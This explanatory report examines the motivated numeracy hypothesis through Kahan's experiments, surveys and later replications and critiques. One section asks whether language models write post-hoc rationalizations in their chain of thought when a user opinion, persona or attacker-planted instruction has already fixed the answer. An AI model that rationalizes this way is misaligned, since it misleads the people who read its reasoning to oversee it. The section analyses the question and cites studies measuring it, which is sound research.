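# Motivated numeracy: whether reasoning skill makes people, and AI systems, better at justifying a favoured conclusion

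## What motivated numeracy claims, and why it is raised about AI

Motivated numeracy is the claim, from political psychology, that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively to favour their own political side, and so end up further apart on divisive questions than people who are bad with numbers. The claim goes back to an experiment by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and three co-authors. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) reported that the most numerate Americans split most along party lines when they read figures about a gun-control law.

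Journalists took up the result at once. *Facts Be Damned* (2013), an article from the Boston radio station WBUR, concluded that smarter people are better at seeing things however they like. The podcaster Ezra Klein later wrote that "the smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them". *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), by the philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, quotes his line as typical of how people now talk about the finding. The corresponding worry about artificial intelligence is that a system that reasons better may only get better at defending a conclusion already set by a bias or an attacker. Whether the human evidence can support that worry depends on which claim is meant, because several different ideas are called motivated numeracy.

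### Skill, reflection and motive

Numeracy here means both the ability and the inclination to use numbers carefully, and psychologists measure it with a short test of word problems. A closely related test is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of three questions that Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but most people immediately think of 10 cents, which would make the bat only 90 cents more expensive than the ball.

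The arithmetic in Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test is easy. The test measures whether people stop to check the first answer that comes to mind. As evidence, Frederick noted that answer sheets often had 10 cents, the wrong answer to one question, crossed out next to the correct answer, 5 cents, but never the reverse. Of his 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates, a third got none of the three questions right and 17% got all of them right.

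Psychologists distinguish two kinds of thinking, System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast and effortless, like recognising your maths teacher when they walk into the room. System 2 is slow and takes effort, and Frederick's example is finding the square root of 19,163 without a calculator. A high CRT score indicates a habit of using System 2 to check the answers System 1 produces. A high numeracy score indicates much the same habit, plus skill with numbers. The two measures also overlap because Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) included all three CRT questions in their numeracy test in the journal version of their paper.

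The "motivated" in "motivated numeracy" comes from a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and she separated the wish to be accurate, whatever the answer, from the wish to arrive at a particular answer. People who want to be accurate, for instance because they expect to defend their judgment to others, tend to think harder and rely less on stereotypes and first impressions, while people who want a particular answer search their memory for whatever supports it. In this report, motivated reasoning always means reasoning steered by the wish for a particular conclusion.

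Kunda argued that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would convince a neutral observer, and accept that conclusion only if they succeed. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures and feel that the evidence supports this hope, without noticing that their memory also holds evidence against it.

### Two accounts of why the public disagrees about facts

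Kahan and his colleagues wanted to know why Americans keep arguing about questions that evidence could settle, such as whether human activity warms the planet or whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. Their experiment tested two competing explanations.

The more familiar explanation for the political split is that people lack skill. Most people know little science and rely on fast, intuitive thinking (System 1), so vivid stories frighten them and people with something to sell mislead them. Kahan and colleagues call this the science comprehension thesis. If it is right, the split should be smaller among more numerate people, and the remedies are better science teaching or leaving technical decisions to expert regulators.

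They argue instead that people have the skill to read evidence but, on some questions, use it for their side. An ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but it may have a large effect on whether friends, neighbours and colleagues trust that citizen. When a factual belief has become a sign of group membership, each person therefore benefits from holding the group's belief, though everyone is worse off when a whole country does so. They use the term "identity-protective cognition" for motivated reasoning that aims to keep a person's beliefs in line with those of their group. They stress that few facts become signs of membership in this way. Americans do not divide by party, for example, over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

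On the identity-protective account, numerate people have as much to lose as anyone else from holding a belief their political side rejects, and they are better at finding reasons to reject it. A correct answer is congenial when it fits the reader's political side and uncongenial when it goes against it. The partisan gap is the difference in accuracy between readers for whom the correct answer is congenial and those for whom it is uncongenial. The account predicts amplification, meaning a wider partisan gap among more skilled readers. In a statistical model, this appears as an interaction between skill and congeniality. Education would not close such a gap, and Kahan and his colleagues conclude that factual questions should be kept from becoming markers of political identity.

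### Three mechanisms behind one phrase

At least three processes could make reasoning skill amplify rationalization, and they have little in common beyond that result.

Kahan and his colleagues propose that selective effort explains motivated numeracy. Their subjects read a contingency table, a two-by-two grid of counts (treated or not, better or worse), and had to compare rates to get the right answer. The numbers were chosen so that a quick glance suggests the wrong answer. If that answer is one the reader's side would dislike, the reader is motivated to check, and a numerate reader who checks will usually find that the table supports the conclusion their side prefers. If the first impression is welcome, the reader feels no need to look again, and numerate readers make the same mistake as everyone else.

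Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that it is odd to call this motivated reasoning. Numerate readers who feel threatened do the calculation correctly, and the motive affects only whether they do it. They describe the process as "motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning", and infer that the pattern, even if real, gives no special support to the identity-protective account. They also object that numerate people check the sums on neutral topics, so the absence of a threat cannot explain why they fail to check a political table that suits their views. Perhaps they fear what they would find, but people don't need numeracy to avoid a calculation.

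Argument production is closer to what most people have in mind when they hear about the finding. Here skilled people find more flaws in unwelcome evidence and more reasons to trust welcome evidence, rather than calculating correctly. This follows naturally from Kunda's view, although she was not writing about differences in ability. If people can believe what they want only when they can construct a case for it, then people who are better at constructing cases should have more freedom to believe what they want. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre quote an early version from the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who expected politically knowledgeable people to be more biased because they have "greater ammunition" against facts they dislike. Political knowledge is different from numeracy, which already makes it risky to cite the two findings together. One difficulty is that people cannot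 knowingly mark down good evidence to keep a belief and still take the belief seriously. They have to be unaware of part of the process, and it is not obvious why numeracy would help with that part.

People can rely on their prior beliefs without wanting a particular conclusion to be true. A prior belief is what someone thought about the factual question before seeing the new evidence, and a sensible reader weighs it against that evidence. Suppose a study's result is three times as likely if a gun ban raises crime as if it lowers crime. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the reader should divide the odds that the ban lowers crime by three.

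- A well-read supporter of the ban, 90% sure that it lowers crime, holds odds of 9 to 1. They fall to 3 to 1, which is 75%.
- A well-read opponent, who gives the same claim 10%, goes from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 27, or about 4%.
- Two people from opposite parties who have never thought about the matter both start at 50% and both end at 25%.

All four reasoned correctly about the study, yet the well-read pair finish 71 points apart, down from 80, while the novices finish in agreement. If skilled people know more and so hold firmer priors, the most skilled will disagree the most even if nobody is rationalizing.

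This is an old objection. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s explained away a whole literature on self-serving judgments by arguing that people had drawn the conclusions that seemed plausible given what they already believed. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard experimental designs often cannot isolate the effect of a motive. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) makes this argument against amplification in particular, since a person's party and prior factual beliefs tend to go together in these experiments. Kahan's answer, as Glüer-Pagin and Spectre set it out, is that group loyalty shapes both what people believed beforehand and how much weight they give the new evidence. That may be so, but an experiment that varies only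 whether the evidence suits a reader's party cannot distinguish his explanation from one in which people reason from their prior beliefs without any such motive.

### A wider gap without more mistakes

The most skilled people can be the most divided without being the most wrong. The numbers below are invented. In each group, 100 people read a table whose correct answer fits their views, and another 100 read one whose correct answer conflicts with their views.

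| Group | Correct, congenial | Correct, uncongenial | Partisan gap | Errors in 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled | 40 | 30 | 10 points | 130 |
| More skilled, version A | 70 | 35 | 35 points | 95 |
| More skilled, version B | 45 | 10 | 35 points | 145 |

In both versions, the accuracy gap between welcome and unwelcome tables is 35 points among skilled readers, more than three times the gap among the less skilled. In version A, skill improves accuracy on both kinds of table, but more when the answer is welcome. In version B, skill does harm, because skilled people reason their way out of correct readings of unwelcome tables. Only version B fits the popular summary that intelligence makes people worse at politics. The pattern that Kahan and colleagues reported is nearer to version A, because their more numerate subjects did better than the less numerate on welcome tables and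 gained little on unwelcome ones. Telling the two versions apart requires the accuracy figures for each kind of table, since the gap is the same size in both.

### The worry about AI

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions and hold conversations. The reasoning text it writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

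The chain of thought is appealing for safety because people can read it, and may hope to see from it why the model answered as it did. It is also where the comparison with human rationalizers suggests itself. If something the text never mentions has already fixed the answer, then the text is a post-hoc rationalization, and a more capable model might write a more convincing one. To get from Kahan's experiment to that conclusion, one needs four premises:

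1. The amplification is real in people.
2. It does not depend on human group loyalty.
3. Language models have something that plays the same role as the human motive.
4. The effect grows with a model's capability.

Replications have had mixed results. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre list studies that found the amplification and several that did not.

The identity-protective account is hard to apply to AI because it relies mainly on group loyalty. In Kahan's account, people misinterpret evidence, or don't check it, because holding the wrong opinion could lose them friends and even income. A language model has no such relationships to protect. Applying the result to AI therefore means assuming that loyalty is only one example of a motive, and that any pull towards a fixed conclusion would have the same effect. Argument production fits this assumption, since Kunda's theory covers every kind of preference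 about the outcome, but selective effort fits less well because it requires a reasoner that works harder when an answer is unwelcome.

Several things might act as the motive in a language model, including an opinion the user has voiced, a political persona the prompt assigns, a habit left over from training, and an instruction an attacker has slipped in. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option, and count its reasoning as motivated when it switches to that option. This definition concerns only what the model does and leaves open whether it wants anything. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) draws directly on the human literature, citing both Kahan's experiment and Kunda's review. Using the same term for both does not settle whether a hint in a prompt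 and a lifelong party allegiance work in the same way.

It is hard to extend the claim from human skill to AI capability because successive generations of language models differ in size, training data and the behaviour their developers rewarded, all at once. Kahan compared people who took the same test in the same few weeks and who differed in numeracy, among other things. The three mechanisms also predict different results for AI. If better models write better one-sided arguments, a person checking their work would be more likely to be misled by each new generation. If better models apply their effort selectively, they would get more answers right, but unevenly. If better models have more well-founded prior beliefs, they might be harder to push off a correct answer with a planted hint.

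## The 2012 survey in which the most science-literate Americans disagreed most about climate change

A year before the gun-control experiment, *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reported a survey with similar results. The survey tested the science comprehension thesis, which predicts that concern about climate change rises with knowledge and skill, and that people of opposite outlooks agree more as they gain both.

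In January 2010, 1,540 American adults from a nationally representative online panel rated how much risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). They also answered eight questions on basic science, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria, and 14 numerical word problems, including the bat-and-ball question, which 12% got right. The researchers combined the two tests into a single score.

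The researchers sorted people mainly by cultural outlook rather than party, based on how much they agreed or disagreed with 12 statements. Six statements measured how far a person accepts social ranks or wants more equality ("We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country"). The other six measured whether a person wants government to leave individuals alone or to look after the common good. "Hierarchical individualists" scored in the top half on both scales, and the theory predicts that they will doubt environmental dangers because accepting them would justify restrictions on industry. "Egalitarian communitarians" scored in the bottom half on both and already suspect industry of causing inequality. On average, the hierarchical individualists leaned Republican and the egalitarian communitarians leaned Democratic, though neither group was far from the centre.

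### How much the gap grew

Across the whole sample, concern about climate change fell very slightly as science literacy and numeracy rose, with correlations of -0.05 and -0.09. Concern varied far more with cultural outlook. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk from climate change at 7.4 out of 10 on average, and hierarchical individualists rated it at 3.15.

Egalitarian communitarians with higher scores were a little more worried about climate change (a correlation of 0.08), while hierarchical individualists with higher scores were a little less worried (-0.12). So the gap between the two groups was widest among the most skilled people, which is the opposite of what the science comprehension thesis predicts.

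The finding holds in that sample, but the effect is small. People with little science knowledge and weak arithmetic were already deeply split. From the coefficients that Kahan and colleagues published, the gap between typical members of the two groups works out at about 4.7 points among people with low scores and about 5.6 points among people with high scores. Most of the increase comes from skilled hierarchical individualists, who were about three-quarters of a point less worried than unskilled ones. Letting the effect of outlook vary with skill raised the share of differences in concern that the statistical model could explain from 30% to 31%, and the improvement only just passed the usual test of significance.

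The same survey asked about nuclear power, and the gap also widened with skill, from roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points on the same calculation. But skilled people of both outlooks were less worried about nuclear power than unskilled people were. The gap grew because worry fell more steeply with skill among hierarchical individualists. Skilled egalitarian communitarians were further from their own group's usual position than unskilled ones were. If skill mainly helped people defend what their group believes, they should have been more worried.

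### Other topics, and two on which nothing happened

Climate change is an unusually bitter subject, so it matters whether the pattern holds for other topics. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked at six topics in the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. They used three measures of education: highest qualification, whether the person had taken science courses at both school and college, and a science quiz. They used two measures of identity: a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, and a three-point scale for whether the person's religion was liberal, moderate or fundamentalist.

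Drummond and Fischhoff ran many tests, so they discussed only results that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. The table shows where, by that standard, the gap was wider among more educated people.

| Topic | Respondents | Political gap wider with | Religious gap wider with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | qualifications, science courses, quiz score | qualifications, quiz score |
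| The Big Bang | 2,058 | qualifications, science courses | qualifications, science courses |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | qualifications, science courses, quiz score | qualifications, science courses |
| Climate change | 141 | science courses, quiz score | no measure |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | no measure | no measure |
| Genetically modified food | 835 | no measure | no measure |

Education was associated with polarization on the topics that already divided Americans by politics or religion. It was not associated with polarization on genetically modified food, which, though controversial, had not become a political or religious issue at the time of the survey. This fits Kahan and his colleagues' claim that only a few facts become signs of group membership. But the climate result rests on 141 people, and knowing more about the polar regions did not widen the gap.

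Some of the questions are also hard to interpret as evidence about reasoning. The stem cell question asked both whether the research was worthwhile and whether government should fund it, so two people could agree on every fact and still answer differently. The questions on evolution and the Big Bang did not let respondents separate their own beliefs from what they knew scientists to believe, and an educated fundamentalist who rejects evolution may know the science well.

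In the same data, people with higher quiz scores were, on average, more likely to accept the Big Bang and human evolution, and to agree with the scientific evidence on nanotechnology. The wider gap among educated people did not mean that they were further from the science as a group.

### Seventeen topics instead of a few

Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, suspected that researchers had drawn general conclusions from a few hot-button issues. They wrote 17 statements on subjects including vaccines, nuclear power, the heritability of IQ and acupuncture. People in a pilot study expected all 17 to be politically divisive. The researchers then asked two samples of Americans, with 691 and 1,018 people in the analysis, how far they agreed with the statements. They measured reasoning by combining the Cognitive Reflection Test with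 two questionnaires, one on willingness to change one's mind when the evidence changes and one on how profound people find randomly generated nonsense.

Democrats and Republicans agreed more than the pilot group had guessed, and better reasoners were generally closer to the scientific position whatever their party. Across 17 statements, two parties and two samples, better reasoning was correlated with the scientific position in 40 of 68 cases, had no clear relation to it in 22 and was correlated with the opposite position in 6. On vaccine safety, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.48 for both parties in both samples.

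Three of the six exceptions involve the statement that some transgender people later change back, which is true but can suggest that this is common. The other three occurred among Republicans in the larger sample, where better reasoners were *less* likely to accept global warming, evolution and the Big Bang. Among Democrats in that sample, better reasoners were more likely to accept them. The smaller sample showed no such reversal on any topic.

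Basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of pro-science belief. Across all the statements, the correlation between the two was 0.36 in one sample and 0.37 in the other, compared with about -0.15 for conservative ideology. Ideology was the better predictor on the four topics where liberals tend to hold the scientific view, which include global warming and evolution, while knowledge was the better predictor on the other 13.

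How much this damages Kahan's account depends on what counts as support for it. Pennycook and colleagues count only cases where skill pushes the two parties in opposite directions, and they found 3 in 34. Amplification requires only that the gap between the parties widen with skill, and skill and party did interact on 12 of the 17 topics. But an interaction alone is weak evidence. On acupuncture, where the parties did not disagree, better reasoning went with scepticism only among Democrats in one sample and only among Republicans in the other. The stricter standard is the right test of the popular idea that thinking harder makes partisans more wrong, and the idea fails it on most topics.

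The study has two weaknesses. Nearly half of the larger sample failed at least one attention check, and the researchers kept those people in after finding that the correlations were much the same without them. The study also did not measure how closely people follow politics. People who don't know their party's position on a scientific question can hardly be loyal to it, so the pattern might be stronger among the politically engaged.

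The same team then tried to strengthen the political motive. In two experiments, with 808 and 911 people in the analysis, participants rated six arguments for or against human-caused climate change on a 100-point scale, and a random half were told to view them "through a political lens". Without that instruction, the gap in agreement between arguments that suited a person's party and those that did not was wider among people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test. It was about 25 points wider for a perfect score than for a score of zero in one experiment, and 32 points wider in the other. With the instruction, these differences shrank to about 9 and 5 points, though only the larger experiment gave a clear result in the main analysis. If skilled people polarize because they are motivated to, strengthening the motive should not have shrunk the difference. But the instruction may have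 made thoughtful people notice their bias and hold it back, and reading a sentence about politics is a much weaker motive than the fear of losing friends.

### Feelings about groups

People can also be polarized in whom they dislike, not just in which facts they accept. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* (Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues, 2024) used data on 9,035 people from the 2012 and 2016 American National Election Studies. Participants took a ten-word vocabulary test, which correlates strongly with general intelligence, and rated how cold or warm they felt toward more than 20 social groups, from feminists to Christian fundamentalists. Separate panels had rated how liberal or conservative each group seemed.

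In 2012, liberals with weaker vocabularies rated a completely conservative group about 12 points colder than a completely liberal one, while liberals with stronger vocabularies rated it 38 points colder. In 2016, the gaps were 30 and 51 points. Conservatives showed a weaker version of the same pattern in 2012, with gaps of 34 and 44 points, and did not show it in 2016.

Cassario and colleagues studied cognitive reflection in a registered report, in which a journal accepts the study plan before the researchers see the data. They used data from 3,498 visitors to Project Implicit, a research website, who had taken at least part of the Cognitive Reflection Test and said which of two groups they preferred. Reflection had no relation to political preference among liberals or conservatives. The change in question format did not seem to explain the null result, because an additional analysis of people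 who had rated groups one at a time also found no relation.

The samples differ in other ways, and the researchers had to estimate many missing test answers statistically, so the contrast between ability and reflection is not conclusive. Still, it weakens the vocabulary result as evidence for motivated numeracy. A vocabulary test measures what people have picked up from reading, not the checking that, in Kahan's theory, people put to partisan use. Cassario and colleagues prefer the explanation that able people know more about politics and can tell which groups are on their side, but their data could not test it. A cold rating of Christian fundamentalists also has no correct answer, so it is not a mistake about evidence.

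### Why surveys cannot pick out the mechanism

Kahan and colleagues attributed the widening gap to something like argument production. The political scientist Arthur Lupia similarly guessed, in Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, that some of the most science-literate critics listen to experts only to come up with counterarguments. That may be true, but the survey respondents rated a risk and did some arithmetic without listening to an expert or reading a study.

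Several other things that come with skill would produce the same answers, including knowing what one's side thinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that liberals who know their party's line on climate change answer 8 out of 10, conservatives who know theirs answer 3, and everyone else answers 5.5. If 40% of the unskilled people in each party know the line, unskilled liberals average 6.5 and unskilled conservatives 4.5, a gap of 2 points. If 80% of the skilled people know it, the averages are 7.5 and 3.5, and the gap doubles to 4 points without anyone weighing any evidence.

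Confidence might also explain the disagreement. Drummond and Fischhoff point out that education may raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge, which would push their answers towards the ends of the scale. They note that earlier surveys also found wider disagreement among people who merely thought they knew a lot about science, and skill at handling evidence does not explain that. Skilled people also read more, so they bring more prior beliefs to any new question.

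Adding more questions to the survey would help only up to a point, because a survey records what people know and believe, and several causes could explain the same answers. If the gap disappeared once researchers controlled for political knowledge, a defender of Kahan's account could reply that loyal partisans learn more about politics because they are loyal. Schooling could also be a cause, since students may adopt their classmates' politics while learning science.

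An experiment would separate these explanations better if it gave everyone the same evidence, with a known right answer, and decided at random whether that answer suited their side. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and said it needed experimental testing. They ran such a test the following year, using figures on gun control.

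## The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

The experiment grew out of a dispute about who should decide how to handle risk, according to notes for a later workshop posted by Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2016). In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the public fights over dangers because it relies on fast, intuitive thinking, and that expert agencies sheltered from politics should make most of the decisions. Kahan, the psychologist Paul Slovic and two others wrote a critique for the *Harvard Law Review*. If Sunstein was right, people who think slowly and carefully about numbers should agree more about what evidence shows.

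Kahan and colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults, whom the polling firm YouGov recruited and questioned online in April and May 2013.

Participants gave their party on a seven-point scale and their ideology on a five-point scale, and the researchers combined the two answers into one left-right score. They called people to the left of the average "liberal Democrats" and people to the right of it "conservative Republicans". These labels overstate how partisan the groups were, since 30% of the sample were independents and 27% called themselves moderates. Participants also took a nine-question numeracy test, on which the average score was 3.7.

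### Four versions of one table

Each participant saw one table and answered one question about it. In the skin-cream versions, participants read that medical researchers had developed a new cream for rashes, that new treatments sometimes make rashes worse, and that rashes also get better or worse on their own. The researchers in the story had given the cream to one group of patients but not to another, and two weeks later counted how many in each group had improved.

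| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to choose whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than those who didn't.

The gun-control versions used the same four numbers in a story about a city government deciding whether to ban people from carrying concealed handguns in public. Officials were unsure whether a ban would reduce crime by taking weapons off the street or increase it by making it harder for law-abiding people to defend themselves. For cities that had recently passed a ban and cities that had not, the table gave the number where crime went down over the next year and the number where it went up.

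For each topic, the researchers made a second version of the table by swapping the two column headings but not the numbers, which reverses the correct answer. If the 223 patients in the top left corner got worse instead of better, the table supports the cream instead of counting against it.

| Version | Left column (223 and 107) | Right column (75 and 21) | A quick glance suggests | Correct answer |
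|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream 1 | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Cream helps | Cream makes rashes worse |
| Skin cream 2 | Rash got worse | Rash got better | Cream makes rashes worse | Cream helps |
| Gun ban 1 | Crime went down | Crime went up | Ban lowers crime | Ban raises crime |
| Gun ban 2 | Crime went up | Crime went down | Ban raises crime | Ban lowers crime |

The swap matters because a conservative who expects gun bans to raise crime would get "Gun ban 1" right without reading the table. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they could compare conservatives whose correct answer fit their views with similar conservatives whose correct answer did not, and do the same for liberals. The arithmetic was the same in every version.

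### How to solve the table

In the first skin-cream version, 223 of the patients who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, an improvement rate of 74.8%. Of those who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse, a rate of 83.6%. Patients who used the cream were less likely to improve, so the correct answer is that the cream makes rashes worse.

Most people use one of two shortcuts on problems like this. One is to read along the top row. Far more treated patients got better (223) than got worse (75), so the cream seems to work. This ignores the patients who had no cream, most of whom also got better. The other shortcut is to read down the left column. More people got better with the cream (223) than without it (107), which also makes the cream seem to work. But the treated group was more than twice as large (298 patients against 128). If the treated patients had recovered at the same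 rate as the untreated ones, about 249 would have got better instead of 223.

Kahan and his colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer. A reader has to use all four numbers to get the right one, but rough ratios are enough. Among patients who used the cream, about three got better for each one who got worse, compared with about five among those who didn't use it.

The difference between the groups is real but modest. By the usual statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap this large among 426 patients a little under 5% of the time, so someone with good reason to trust the cream could sensibly keep trusting it. But participants only had to choose which conclusion the figures supported, and that question had a right answer.

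### The rival predictions

Kahan and colleagues wanted to compare two theories. Both predict that numerate people will do better on the skin-cream tables, where nobody has a political stake, and both allow for some partisan gap on the gun tables.

The gap should shrink as numeracy rises if the science comprehension thesis is right, and grow if the identity-protective account is right.

The version in which the ban lowers crime shows why it should grow. The largest number in the table is the 223 cities that passed a ban and saw crime go up, so a quick glance suggests that bans backfire. A liberal finds this unwelcome and looks again. If she is good with numbers, she works out that crime fell in 25% of cities with a ban and 16% of cities without one, and gives the right answer. A less numerate liberal may also look again, but is less likely to find the right comparison. A conservative, however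 numerate, likes the first impression and doesn't look again. Swapping the column headings reverses the roles of liberals and conservatives.

The identity-protective account therefore predicts that numeracy will improve accuracy a great deal when the correct answer is congenial, because the first impression is then unwelcome, but hardly at all when the correct answer is uncongenial.

### What people answered

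Across all four versions, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. Random guessing would have produced 50%, so the shortcuts were misleading people. On the skin-cream tables, even the more numerate half of the sample got only 48% right. Accuracy reached 75% only among the top tenth, who had answered at least seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly. On the gun-control tables, the top tenth got 57% right.

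The 18-point drop is the simplest evidence that politics interfered with skill, but it is imprecise. If a tenth of the sample scored that high, each percentage comes from about 55 people, and the margin of error on the drop is nearly as large as the drop.

According to the abstract, responses on gun control were less accurate overall. This is true of the most numerate participants but doesn't seem to be true of the average one. In the published regression, someone with average numeracy and middling politics had about a 40% chance of reading a gun-control table correctly and a 33% chance of reading a skin-cream table correctly.

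To measure the partisan gap, Kahan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to all 1,111 answers. They used it to estimate how often a clear liberal and a clear conservative would be right if each had either three or seven correct answers on the numeracy test.

On the gun-control tables, people with seven correct answers on the numeracy test were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it did not. Among people with three correct answers, the gap was 25 points. The gap was therefore 20 points wider among the more numerate, with a margin of error of 16 points either way. On the skin-cream tables, the two political sides did not differ meaningfully at either level of skill.

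The phrase "low numeracy" is also a little misleading, because three correct answers is only slightly below the average of 3.7. The experiment compares these fairly ordinary people with a small group who scored seven, far above the average. The researchers noticed that numeracy made little difference until scores reached somewhere between five and seven.

### Where the wider gap comes from

The estimates for each kind of reader show whether the gap widened because skilled people did better on welcome tables or because they did worse on unwelcome ones. The accuracy figures below are calculated from Kahan and colleagues' published regression coefficients. The last column gives their own estimates of the gain, which differ slightly because they were obtained by simulation.

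| Reader and correct answer | Right, with 3 of 9 on numeracy | Right, with 7 of 9 | Published gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, ban raises crime (congenial) | 63% | 86% | 21 (±16) |
| Liberal, ban lowers crime (congenial) | 40% | 72% | 32 (±20) |
| Conservative, ban lowers crime (uncongenial) | 19% | 20% | 3 (±16) |
| Liberal, ban raises crime (uncongenial) | 35% | 46% | 11 (±20) |

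When the correct answer was congenial, numeracy added 21 points for conservatives and 32 for liberals, an average of 26.5. When it was uncongenial, numeracy added 3 and 11 points, an average of 7, and neither gain is distinguishable from zero. The difference between the averages is 19.5 points, which rounds to the 20-point widening.

Numerate people were therefore wrong no more often than others on any of the four kinds of table, so the popular summary that intelligence makes people worse at politics does not fit the result.

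In one sense, though, politics reduced the accuracy of numerate readers more than that of others. On average across the two versions of each topic and the two political sides, a reader with seven correct answers on the numeracy test got about 64% of skin-cream tables right, but only 33% of gun tables whose correct reading went against their politics. A reader with three correct answers got 31% and 27%. The more numerate reader was therefore 33 points more accurate on skin cream, but only 6 or 7 points more accurate on unwelcome evidence about guns.

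Someone of average numeracy and moderate politics was also 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the table showed that the ban raised crime than when it showed that the ban lowered it, which the researchers had not predicted. This difference is about as large as the partisan gap among less numerate readers. Kahan and his colleagues suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected the ban not to work, and so checked more carefully when the table seemed at first glance to show that it did. That is plausible, but it relies on people's expectations rather than on what their group wanted them to believe.

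Participants chose one of two conclusions. The researchers did not ask them to explain their choice, criticise the study or write an argument, though most retellings imply that participants gave reasons. The result therefore can't show that numerate people are better at inventing reasons.

### Why misreading the table might be rational

Kahan and his colleagues do not regard the numerate partisans as irrational. They argue that nobody can call a way of handling information irrational without knowing what the person is trying to achieve with it. Settling for a quick and welcome reading of the data is a mistake for someone who wants to know whether gun bans reduce crime, but it serves someone who wants to keep the trust of friends and colleagues, since one citizen's mistake about gun bans does that citizen no harm.

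They call this expressive rationality, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and others. People use reason, and use it well, to express who they are and where they belong. If that is right, the best reasoners should do it most, as the amplification suggests. Careful thinking is tiring, so people can be expected to make the effort only when they sense some advantage in it. In their words, citizens on these issues must choose between "crediting the best available evidence or simply being who they are".

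The argument explains how sensible people can produce a foolish public debate, but the experiment tested only part of it. The researchers did not measure what participants stood to lose socially, and participants answered an online questionnaire that their friends would never see. A liberal could also have said that one set of figures favoured gun owners without changing her mind about guns. The theory applies here only if people protect their social standing out of habit, even when nothing threatens it. They might well do so, since habits persist when nobody is watching, but that is an extra assumption.

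The claim that being wrong does a person no harm also holds only for some topics. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre give the example of Covid vaccines. Scepticism about them became a mark of membership in some conservative groups in the United States, and many people risked their lives by refusing the vaccine. Such cases count against the theory if it says that people protect their group identity because doing so is in their interest. They don't if it says only that people protect their group identity, but then it gives no reason to call the behaviour rational. The two philosophers add that a belief can be useful to hold and still be unjustified by the evidence, so even if misreading the data were in someone's interest, it would not be good reasoning about guns.

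### Where the motive enters

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre's main objection is that selective effort is not motivated reasoning. They rely on Kahan's own definition from his other work, where politically motivated reasoning means giving evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits one's group. For example, a gun owner might decide that a study is badly designed only after seeing that it favours a ban. Kahan and his colleagues explain their experiment without supposing that anyone weighed evidence in this way.

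Their second objection is that numerate people also check sums on neutral topics, where no answer threatens their views. The absence of a threat therefore cannot be the whole reason why some readers stopped checking when they reached a wrong answer they liked.

Readers of the table have to do the calculation before they can see that the correct answer is unwelcome, and skilled partisans seem not to have done it when the answer went against their side. A common misreading of the experiment overlooks this. The philosopher Neil Levy, for example, describes skilled partisans as recognising that the correct answer threatens them and then holding back their careful thinking.

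The objection can be tested against the skin-cream tables, where numerate people had no stake in the answer and got it right about 64% of the time. On the gun-control tables, when the right answer was congenial and the first impression therefore annoying, that figure rose to about 79%, a gain of 15 points. When the right answer was uncongenial and the first impression therefore pleasant, it fell to about 33%, a loss of 31 points. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that about two-thirds of the partisan gap among numerate people came from a failure to check pleasant answers, and only about a third from extra checking of annoying ones. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre are right to object that a missing threat cannot explain the larger part.

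Kahan could answer that a pleasant first impression is different from a neutral one. Nobody hopes that a fictional skin cream will fail, so a careful reader gets no satisfaction from the first impression and has no reason to stop there. But people often stop looking when they find what they were hoping for, such as evidence that their own side was right. Kahan hints at this in his paper when he describes numerate readers as disengaging from the table once it gratified them.

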